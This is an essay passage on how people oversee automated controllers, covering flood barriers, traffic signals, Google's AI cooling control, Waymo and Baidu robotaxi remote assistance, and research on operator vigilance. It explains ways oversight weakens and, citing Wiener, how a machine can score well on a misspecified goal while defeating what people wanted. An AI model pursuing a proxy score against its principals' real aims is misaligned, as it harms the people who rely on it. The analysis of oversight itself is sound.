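The estimate of one in ten covers the whole closure, including many pumps, valves and controllers that an operator pressing buttons would also have depended on. It shows that replacing a fallible decision-maker leaves most of a system's other weaknesses in place, but not that a person would have done better.

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reach one in 1,000 and considered a looser requirement. A study found that at one in 100, between 6 and 12 kilometers of dikes behind the barrier would need raising, and the agency adopted that figure. To meet it, Rijkswaterstaat introduced stricter, risk-based maintenance and wrote formal procedures for staff to repair or work around faults during a closure. This gave people a role again in a process from which the designers had removed them to avoid human error.

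### How the analysis counts human intervention

Rijkswaterstaat's reliability analysis starts with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the barrier's failure to close back to the component failures that could cause it. Software uses the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would stop the barrier from closing. Where staff have a suitable procedure for a combination, analysts multiply the combination's probability by the chance that the procedure fails too.

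An example with invented numbers shows how much this second step can matter. Suppose a barrier fails to close if its only controller fails (probability 0.002) or if two pumps fail together (probability 0.0001), for a total of about 0.0021. If staff can replace a failed controller in time on nine occasions out of ten, the controller's contribution falls to 0.0002 and the total to 0.0003, a sevenfold improvement with the same equipment. If they succeed only half the time, the total is 0.0011, so the result now depends mainly on a guess about how often staff will succeed.

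At the Maeslant Barrier, these guesses come from the same nuclear-industry handbook, and Waasdorp reports that nobody has checked them against the performance of the barrier's own staff. To see how much training might matter, he assumed a current failure probability of 1 percent with normally trained staff. His model then gave 0.4 percent with highly trained staff and 9 percent with poorly trained staff. This range is probably too wide, because he scaled the whole 1 percent with human error, including failures that no one on site could repair. Even so, the barrier may need its staff to intervene well to meet its legal requirement, although it needs no human intervention "in principle".

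People can also make mistakes long before a storm. One expert told Waasdorp about a water pump that had not been tested after maintenance. Nobody noticed the fault until the barrier needed the pump. Automating the closure does not prevent such mistakes, and it may leave them hidden for longer, since staff have few chances to find them when a barrier rarely moves.

### What critics say the analysis leaves out

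In its 2022 statutory assessment of the barrier, Rijkswaterstaat itself found that outsiders could not verify the analysis, because the assumptions, data and modeling approach were not transparent enough. According to Mooyaart, the agency's reliability experts also believe the analysis misses important ways the barrier could fail. The fault trees fill more than 1,200 pages, and he considers them difficult, perhaps impossible, to adapt.

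Waasdorp listed 58 possible omissions and examined three more closely. The first was unverified human intervention. The second was aging, since the model treats most components as equally likely to fail every year, although analysts adjust the figures for some worn parts. The third was everything experts suspected was missing but nobody had quantified, most notably the effect of weather. The analysis assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on the storm, yet the barrier has never closed in a storm as severe as it is designed for. One of the four experts who gave estimates thought such conditions might double the probability of failure. Another thought human decisions made the barrier more reliable, and so estimated their added risk as negative.

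Waasdorp combined all the experts' events and calculated a failure probability of 31 to 34 percent, which he calls indicative only. Even "indicative" overstates the figure's value, because his formula counts the barrier's original 1 percent again for every event on the list and would produce about 30 percent even if none of the events added any risk. The individual objections deserve more attention than the total. Mooyaart estimates that failure to close accounts for more than 70 percent of the flood frequency in Rotterdam, so an error in this probability would affect most of the city's calculated flood risk.

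### London leaves the decision to a person

The Thames Barrier also closes on forecasts of high water, but a person, the Duty Controller, makes the final decision. *The Thames Barrier*, the public page of its operator, the Environment Agency, explains that no single water level triggers a closure and that a mathematical matrix of river flow, tide and surge guides the choice. Forecasters supply the information around the clock but do not decide, as one of them stressed in the Environment Agency's *Keeping London safe from flooding* (2015).

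London's arrangement is workable partly because its controllers have time and practice. The agency can forecast dangerous conditions up to 36 hours ahead, and the gates close about four hours before the surge peaks. The barrier closed against floods 221 times between 1982 and November 17, 2025, about five times a year, and staff also operate it every month as a test. Rotterdam's designers expected one storm closure about every ten years and planned one test closure a year, so an operator there might make the decision only two or three times in a career.

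The two barriers use much the same information. Rotterdam's rules also take account of the river, and London's controller works from a matrix that other people drew up in advance. Unlike Rotterdam's computer, the controller can depart from the matrix when a particular tide does not fit it, and is answerable for doing so or for failing to. Rotterdam's standby team has a comparable power, but it has to interrupt a closure already under way or order one that the computer has not started. The barriers' records do not show which arrangement is safer, because their equipment, rivers and number of closures differ too much for a fair comparison.

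### A goal is a set of weights and limits

The 3.00-meter closing level reflects a judgment about costs. If a closure costs C and a flood would cost L, closing is worthwhile when the probability of a flood without it is greater than C/L. If a flood would cost 2,000 times as much as a closure, the barrier should close at any probability above one in 2,000. A fixed level applies the same judgment to every storm, whether the port is crowded with ships or almost empty. Mooyaart explains that operators also set the level below the one at which the dikes inland would probably fail, which leaves a safety margin for forecast errors, river water and wind.

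Most controllers in a city have to balance more than two outcomes. Engineers usually express the goal of such a controller as a sum to minimize:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Here each d is the total delay of one group, such as bus passengers or people on foot, and each w is that group's weight. The weights determine how much delay to one group is justified by a saving for another. If a second of a bus passenger's time has a weight of 2 and a second of a driver's time has a weight of 1, the controller will delay a driver by up to two seconds to save a bus passenger one second. Engineers also set limits that the controller may not break, such as a minimum green time or a maximum wait for pedestrians.

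Limits are necessary because minimizing total delay can mean treating someone very badly. Suppose one pedestrian wants to cross a road with steady traffic. Stopping the cars would delay 12 people by 10 seconds each, adding 120 person-seconds of delay, while making the pedestrian wait another 10 seconds adds only 10. The comparison is the same every 10 seconds, so the pedestrian never gets to cross. A maximum wait of 60 seconds forces the signal to change. At that moment, the limit has the same effect as giving the pedestrian more than 12 times the weight of a person in a car, though few engineers would specify such a weight explicitly.

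The unit of measurement matters as much as the weights. For example, a signal controller might have to choose between switching the lights now and holding them for another 10 seconds. Switching now delays 8 cars carrying 10 people by 10 seconds. Holding delays one bus and two pedestrians, 42 people in all, also by 10 seconds.

| What the controller counts | Cost of switching now | Cost of holding | Result |
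|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 8 × 10 = 80 vehicle-seconds | 1 × 10 = 10 vehicle-seconds | It holds |
| People | 10 × 10 = 100 person-seconds | 42 × 10 = 420 person-seconds | It switches |

The traffic, sensors and software can be identical in both cases. Nobody approves either action, so the person who chose the unit has decided who waits. That person may not have noticed making a choice, because the wire loops in the road already count vehicles. That count leaves out the two pedestrians. City Brain's method of dividing green time also leaves out pedestrians.

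Counting people can also give the wrong result, because it depends on an accurate passenger count. With fewer than 8 people on the bus, making it wait causes less delay than stopping the cars. If the controller uses a fixed figure of 40 passengers per bus, it will stop 8 cars late at night for a bus carrying only the driver. A limit can override either count. For example, the lights change once the two pedestrians have waited as long as the rules permit.

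### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may act so fast that it finishes before people understand what it is doing and see that it is wrong. If they cannot interfere effectively once it has started, he argued, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring the games differ from what the country actually wants, the machine could win on points and sacrifice everything the country was fighting for.

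Arthur Samuel, whose checkers-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation the same year. Samuel argued that a machine has no will and only carries out people's intentions. That is true of the signal controller, but it does not answer Wiener, whose argument does not require the machine to want anything. A controller that counts vehicles makes 42 people wait for 10 while following its instructions perfectly.

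Wiener's condition that nobody can interfere in time holds only partly for the Maeslant Barrier. Its gates take hours to close, and the team can intervene throughout if it can tell a mistaken closure from a necessary one while the storm is still approaching. The condition fits the traffic signal better because each error is hardly worth anyone's intervention. Each time the controller holds when it should have switched, people lose a net 320 person-seconds. If that happens 100 times a day at one junction, they lose almost nine person-hours. An operator watching the lights would see nothing unusual, and only someone who added up the delays in person-seconds would notice the harm.

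### Is choosing the goal a form of control?

One argument that setting a goal is a form of control comes from law. A legislature sets a speed limit without approving anyone's journey, yet most people would say it has some control over how fast they drive. A general rule can govern far more actions than its makers could examine. They can also write it without the pressure of an emergency, consider many cases together, and make it the same for everyone.

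The Maeslant Barrier supports this argument. According to the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2023), the government's reviewer of large computer projects, Dutch law allows the barrier to fail in at most one closure in 100, and allows one in ten at the smaller Hartel Barrier nearby, which the same computer controls. When Rijkswaterstaat loosened the Maeslant requirement from one in 1,000, it accepted ten times the chance of failure rather than attempt improvements it considered infeasible.

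An automatic rule can also prevent delays that a person might allow under pressure. Waasdorp notes that ships or harbor authorities have an economic interest in delaying a closure, and that such delays have occurred in test closures. An official who had to approve each closure would face this pressure just when the barrier needed to close. A computer that proceeds without the harbor's confirmation carries out the decision people made earlier, when they could weigh the port's losses against a flood more calmly.

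However, the comparison with law assumes that people can read the rule and dispute it. A speed limit is posted on a sign, but the choice between vehicles and people may be a software setting, and residents who wait too long at a crossing cannot see that anyone made it. Even specialists can misread the rules, as Goorden and colleagues did with the harbor's confirmation. The designers had used mathematical notation for much of the barrier's software but had left the decision rules in ordinary text. In *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) used a computer to check the program that moves the gates, but no such check could establish that 3.00 meters is the right level.

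Approving each action would not necessarily expose the trade-off either. An operator who saw only "8 vehicles against 1" on a screen would probably hold the lights too. But an operator at the window might notice the full bus, and someone who has to approve 100 such cases may start to ask what is missing from the numbers. Once the system pursues the goal without approvals, the city has to look for such omissions deliberately, for example by calculating last month's delays in both units and publishing the difference.

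The other weakness of general rules is that their makers cannot foresee every case. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but somebody has to decide whether it applies to a bicycle or a toy car. In law, judges make that decision, and they can consider what the rule was for. A conventional controller cannot do this, and it does not respond to changes that its measurements miss. (An AI agent can interpret a goal, but that creates other problems.) The comparison with law therefore holds only where somebody does the judge's job, as the standby team does in Rotterdam, and most traffic signals have nobody doing it.

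Not all changes of this kind are sudden. van den Brink and de Goederen (2017), in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, calculated what a rising sea would do to a barrier with a fixed closing level. They combined weather forecasts from 1981 to 2015 into more than 6,000 simulated years and ran them through a model of North Sea surges. Closures become twice as frequent with every 18 centimeters of sea-level rise. Starting from one closure in ten years, the average interval after a rise of h centimeters is

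T = 10 × 2^(−h/18) years.

If the sea level rose 36 centimeters, which is within the range of 15 to 40 centimeters cited for 2050, the barrier would have to close once every two and a half years. Every 10 centimeters of rise also doubles the frequency of two closures within a month. The second closure might then be needed while the barrier is under repair.

The 3.00-meter rule would then cost the port about four times as much as intended, and the gates would need to work four times as often. Raising the level would spare the shipping but let higher water reach the dikes inland, which might need strengthening first. Either choice could be right, but if nobody reviews the number, the balance between the port and the city will shift a little every year even though the barrier still operates correctly under the rule.

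## Why do people stop approving individual actions?

The designers of the Maeslant Barrier gave the decision to a computer because they expected it to make fewer mistakes than people. But most systems lose the approval step because approval takes too long, there are too many actions to approve, or the people needed would cost more than the system saves. These pressures grow as a system expands, so an approval step that worked well in a pilot can fail a few years later even though nobody decided to weaken it.

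### Speed and volume

Some systems, such as the relays that protect power lines, act too fast for a person to approve any of their actions, but in a robotaxi speed rules out approval only for certain actions. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, employs remote assistance agents who answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American center, and 250 milliseconds if the center is abroad. A car moving at 40 km/h therefore covers 3 to 6 meters before it receives an answer, even if the agent responds instantly. If the agent takes five seconds, the car covers more than 50 meters. An agent can't approve an emergency stop in time, but can approve a decision to set off from a standstill, as long as the car is safe where it stands.

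Even when actions can wait for approval, there may be too many for people to review. If all of Boston's 900 or so signalized junctions ran on a 90-second cycle, they would complete 864,000 cycles a day. At five seconds per approval, the city would need 50 people on duty at all times, and at that pace they probably wouldn't catch many bad cycles.

### Google's data centers

Google's data centers moved from approval to direct control in about two years, partly because the people doing the approving wanted to stop.

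A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which chillers, pumps and cooling towers carry away. Operators set the water temperature and flow and decide how many of these machines to run. These choices interact, because warmer cooling water means less work for the chillers but can mean more for the pumps and fans. The best combination changes with the weather and the computing load. In 2014 the Google engineer Jim Gao trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on about 184,000 past readings. It predicted the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computers used, with an average error of about 0.4 percent.

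Google and its AI company DeepMind then built a system that recommended settings, and operators applied them. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported that saving from tests at a working data center.

Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that data centre operators learned some useful practices from an AI system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

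In the system that followed, software takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. It predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, then picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that meets a set of safety constraints. The local control system checks the choice against its own limits before applying it. An operator who spent three minutes reviewing each of the 288 daily decisions would need more than 14 hours a day.

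Google replaced operators' approval with other controls. The software discards actions whose effects the model can't predict with enough confidence. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the plant then returns to its conventional rules. Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. Engineers therefore had to write down limits that an experienced operator might previously have applied from memory.

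Savings under direct control rose from 12 percent at the start to about 30 percent after nine months, as the system gathered data. The 40 percent saved with the recommendations came from an early test, while the 30 percent was an average from continuous operation, so the difference doesn't show that direct control saved less. Google reported both figures itself.

### When an approver costs more than the machine saves

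Automated control saves less energy in ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent over the existing controls when DeepMind software ran the cooling at two commercial sites.

A review of 104 papers on field trials suggests that these results are typical. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) covers two kinds of advanced heating and cooling control, one that uses a model of the building to plan ahead and one that learns from the results of its own actions. The reviewers judged that 71 percent of the trials had designs that could give unreliable estimates, for example because of how they compared the new controller with the old one. In the remaining trials, cost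 savings averaged 16 percent in homes and 13 percent in commercial buildings.

Suppose an office building spends $200,000 a year on heating and cooling, and new controls would save 13 percent, or $26,000. That would not pay one operator's salary, and staffing a post around the clock takes four or five people. An owner who had to have every adjustment approved would do better to keep the old controls. The business case is uncertain even without an approver, since only 13 of the 104 papers reported or discussed the costs of installing, running and maintaining the new controls.

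In an office, a bad adjustment usually causes a few hours of discomfort, so it is easy to justify no longer having people approve each one. Robotaxi companies face a similar trade-off, but mistakes can do much more harm.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 human agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer questions that the cars send and do not watch the cars continuously. Each question goes to an agent with the right training, and the car's software can reject the answer.

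The ratio of 1 to 43 counts parked cars as well as moving ones, so Waymo's weekly totals of more than 400,000 rides and 4 million miles give a better measure of human attention. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for questions. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, about 1,600 are moving at any moment. Assigning a supervisor to each moving car would take about 1,600 people on duty instead of 70.

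Commentators disagree about what the small number means. One analysis quoted by Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of progress, takes it as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone. It adds that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles on the road but have since loosened the rule. The newsletter *Understanding AI*, also quoted by Human Progress, points out that the low number has big implications for Waymo's commercial viability. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that every robotaxi still depends on remote people and should be judged by whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough.

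Evidence is missing on how often remote agents change what a car does. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their agents intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office. Waymo told the senator in a letter that its request rates and operator-to-vehicle ratios are confidential, though it had published the two numbers needed to calculate its overall ratio. It also said that the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it has the data to show how often an agent's answer changed what the car did.

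The staffing figure also describes an average day. By November 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown by about half, to 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Keeping the February ratio would take about 105 agents. But an average ratio doesn't show how many agents a company needs when hundreds of cars request help within the same hour, as happened in San Francisco two months before Waymo published its figure.

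### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals began going dark around noon. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

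Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests began to rise far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections while traffic built up behind them. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up parking cars or calling them back.

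California's rules define a stoppage as a driverless car standing for at least 120 seconds, unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages in the area, and in more than 96 percent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Several accounts treated the number of stoppages as the number of vehicles, although only 829 cars were there and each stopped about twice on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled ones.

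The number is an imperfect measure of the backlog because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers, and it leaves out waits shorter than two minutes.

People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to SFCTA, and first responders moved at least two of them. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two cars.

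A few of the stopped cars did far more harm than the rest. SFCTA reports that at least three hindered emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. There may have been other cases. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cautioned in its own filing that San Francisco's records could not fully show the effects on emergency response.

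The city could not easily get Waymo to move a particular car. At a hearing covered by KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, an official said city dispatchers had called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one had spent 53 minutes on hold. The people who knew which car was blocking an ambulance therefore had to wait to report it. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, directly and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, and the company complied, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. A state law has since required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

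Waymo calls its agents advisers, but when a car was waiting at a dark traffic signal, their answer was in effect an approval. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considers the difference between advice and approval important. In the usual classification of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle handles its own difficulties, while a level 3 vehicle may hand them to a person. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane until somebody helps, in a way that a human driver would not.

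At first the public could not tell how large the problem was. At a regulatory conference on January 9, a Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data that day. It released the total three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in future.

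### How the queue forms

A standard formula from queueing theory shows how a staff that copes easily on normal days can be overwhelmed within an hour. Each car drives for an average of Z minutes, sends a request, and stands for R minutes until an agent has dealt with it. It therefore makes one request every Z + R minutes, and N cars make N/(Z + R) requests a minute. Once the system has settled down, agents answer requests at the same rate, X. Rearranging gives

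R = N/X − Z.

Waymo has not published the real figures, so the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose 800 cars are in a blackout, each makes a request after every 3 minutes of driving, and 70 agents take 30 seconds per request. At full capacity, the agents answer 140 requests a minute. Each request then takes 800/140 − 3, or about 2.7 minutes, though an agent works on it for only half a minute. At any moment, about 380 of the 800 cars are stopped.

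On a normal day, with one request for every hour of driving, the same cars make about 13 requests a minute. The agents could handle ten times as many, so there is no queue and each request takes half a minute.

| Case | Cars | Minutes driven between requests | Agents | Minutes per request | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 800 | 60 | 70 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Blackout | 800 | 3 | 70 | 2.7 | 380 |
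| Blackout, agents take 60 seconds | 800 | 3 | 70 | 8.4 | 590 |
| Blackout, twice as many agents | 800 | 3 | 140 | 0.5 | 114 |
| Blackout, half as many requests | 800 | 6 | 70 | 0.5 | 62 |
| Blackout, half as many cars | 400 | 3 | 70 | 0.5 | 57 |

With 800 cars and 70 agents, the queue starts to build quite suddenly when cars drive for less than about 5.2 minutes between requests. With longer drives, the agents keep up, apart from short waits when several requests arrive together. Operators would therefore learn little from years of prompt answers on normal days about how close the system was to its limit. If a chaotic street made each decision take a minute instead of 30 seconds, the total time would more than triple.

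The true delay could have been longer or shorter than the formula gives, because the 829 cars were not all in the area at once, the agents also served other cities, and some agents were qualified only for certain kinds of request. The formula also assumes that a car drives off as soon as it has its answer, but in San Francisco some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith suggests that some requests may have to be answered before others to clear such a jam. He warns that a system that sorts and assigns requests badly can create spiraling delays even worse than the shortage of agents would explain.

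### Fewer questions

A company can shorten the queue by hiring agents, taking cars off the road or having the cars request help less often. Extra agents are expensive because most would be idle until the next blackout. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or pass requests to another center. Taking cars off the road reduces fare revenue, but it keeps a person available for each car that requests help.

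Waymo chose mainly to reduce its cars' requests for confirmation. It said it had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information and reduces their requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests and changed its staffing for large incidents, but its representative could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

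One decision about a region thus replaces many decisions about single crossings. In terms of the four tasks of oversight, Waymo moved people from action approval to goal-setting. This is probably an improvement for cars that would have crossed safely anyway, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that most would have. Waymo has not published how often agents told cars to wait, so the safety benefit of the confirmations is unknown. Removing the check would be reckless if agents refused one request in 10, but keeping it would mostly have caused traffic jams if they refused one in 100,000.

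Agents can also make a car less safe. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice, but in this case the agent's approval introduced a mistake and the software did not catch it.

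A car that requests fewer confirmations from people has to recognize more by itself. In a blackout, police officers often direct traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet for a software update, in part because the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes this as a problem with handling manually controlled intersections. The fault may be unrelated to the changes Waymo made after the blackout, but it involves the kind of intersection where a person's confirmation might have helped.

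People still intervene, but increasingly by restricting the whole fleet. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, 2026, after the company's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A week later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of flooding (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). San Francisco's mayor then announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service in the city from November 23, before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

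Pausing service before a storm does not require a queue of agents, but someone has to foresee the problem. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that holiday traffic in July 2026 held Waymo cars in place until their batteries ran out, and they blocked streets for hours. Confirming fewer crossings does not help a car with a flat battery. After the December 2025 blackout, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, called for regulation of how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

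### The Wuhan stoppage

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 vehicles were reportedly affected, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, while ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) estimates 80 to 100. The police reported no injuries, but there were several rear-end collisions.

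Passengers who asked for help had very different experiences. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds, was told there was a network fault and got out. ifeng reports that another was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours and got no effective help from either the emergency button or the back-seat telephone. Traffic police eventually got that passenger out.

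The only official explanation appears to be the police's preliminary finding of a system failure. The city's transport bureau announced an investigation on April 2 and promised to publish the results, but by early September Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. ifeng attributes the stoppage to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped each car where it was. That would fit the passenger's account of a network fault, but neither account is official.

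If that explanation is right, the two cities had nearly opposite problems. In San Francisco the connection worked but the agents could not keep up, and most cars drove on after waiting. In Wuhan more agents would have made no difference, because the cars could not reach them. In both cities, a car that did not get the outside support it needed stopped in traffic, which is safe for one car on a quiet street but dangerous when 100 cars do it on main roads at night.

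Chinese authorities responded more strongly. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on April 1 and resumed it only in August, in a few outlying districts. China also stopped authorizing robotaxis for several months and resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

ifeng reports that a draft mandatory national safety standard, completed in June, covers cases where communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The driving system must then respond reasonably using its own equipment and may not leave the problem to a remote assistant. Under this rule, a company could still have people approve some of a car's actions, but it could not sell a car that cannot act without their approval.

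## Do supervisors still notice and correct a machine's errors?

People who no longer approve a machine's actions usually still monitor it. Grid operators, metro controllers and the standby team at the Maeslant Barrier are all there to catch the automation's errors. Psychologists have found good reasons to doubt that people do this well, but most of their experiments gave students simplified tasks, and few so far have tested working operators.

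### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can worsen the problems with its human operator. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator everything else, including emergencies nobody foresaw. Handling an emergency takes more skill than ordinary operation, but the operator gets less practice because the machine does the ordinary work.

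When operators stop controlling a process by hand, their physical skill fades first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, but the same person out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't easily tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people readily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator facing a sudden fault in an automated plant doesn't have that time, and so lacks an up-to-date picture of the process.

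Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 showed that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators log the readings helps less than one might expect, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

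A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The lift station's pump moves 400 liters a minute, and the well holds 1,000 liters between the start and stop levels, so each run lasts 5 minutes when the inflow is 200 liters a minute. If wear reduces the pump to 250 liters a minute, each run lasts 20 minutes, but the level still moves between the same two marks and no alarm goes off. Unless somebody checks the running times, the crew learns of the fault when rain brings more than 250 liters a minute and the well overfills. Bainbridge proposed that the automation also monitor for unusual trends and be designed to fail obviously.

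A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, a problem she considered nearly impossible to solve. If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at correcting errors. Google's cooling software makes 288 decisions a day. If one in 10,000 were bad, it would make a bad decision about every 35 days. If five people shared the monitoring around the clock, each would be on duty for about two bad decisions a year.

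### Experiments on taking over

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Students made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and the experimenters varied how much of the decision it made. After the system failed, the students took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what it meant. Students who had kept a larger role in the decisions lost less of this awareness.

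In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and used a statistic called Kendall's tau to see whether the results followed the same order. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D)/(C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated version had the higher score and D is the number in which it had the lower one. A tau of +1 means the score rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

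| Measure | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload | −0.24 | Lower, though possibly by chance |

Operators' awareness seemed most likely to suffer when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. On this evidence, software that locates a fault on a power line harms an operator's awareness less than software that also recommends which switches to open.

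Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown, so the evidence on breakdowns is thinner than it first appears. The statistical test was also designed to detect only harm. With a test for an effect in either direction, the probability of getting such a result by chance alone would have been about 6 percent, just above the usual cut-off of 5 percent.

Jamieson and Skraaning make the more basic objection, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone but students. One of these four found that automation had no effect on air traffic controllers on any measure, and another found that airline pilots did better with more automation. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scale simulator, and their awareness improved as more of their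 procedures were automated. They conclude that little evidence supports the trade-off in complex work.

That conclusion is fair for routine operation, but Bainbridge worried mainly about breakdowns. Of these experiments with professionals, only the one with air traffic controllers measured how they coped after the automation had failed completely. One null result isn't enough to establish whether experience protects people from becoming less able to take over.

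Professionals in a real control room might notice more errors than students in a laboratory, because they know their systems far better than students do after a few hours of training. They might also notice fewer, because they have much more to watch. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Information Visualisation for Improved Situational Awareness & Critical Decision Making*, studied the control room of Australia's electricity market operator, where each workstation has seven screens. They tracked the eye movements of two operators during training scenarios. One operator took two and a half minutes to investigate an alarm, moving from the alarm list to a network diagram, the market system and the equipment-control system. Operators have to combine these sources in their heads because the programs are poorly integrated and present information inconsistently.

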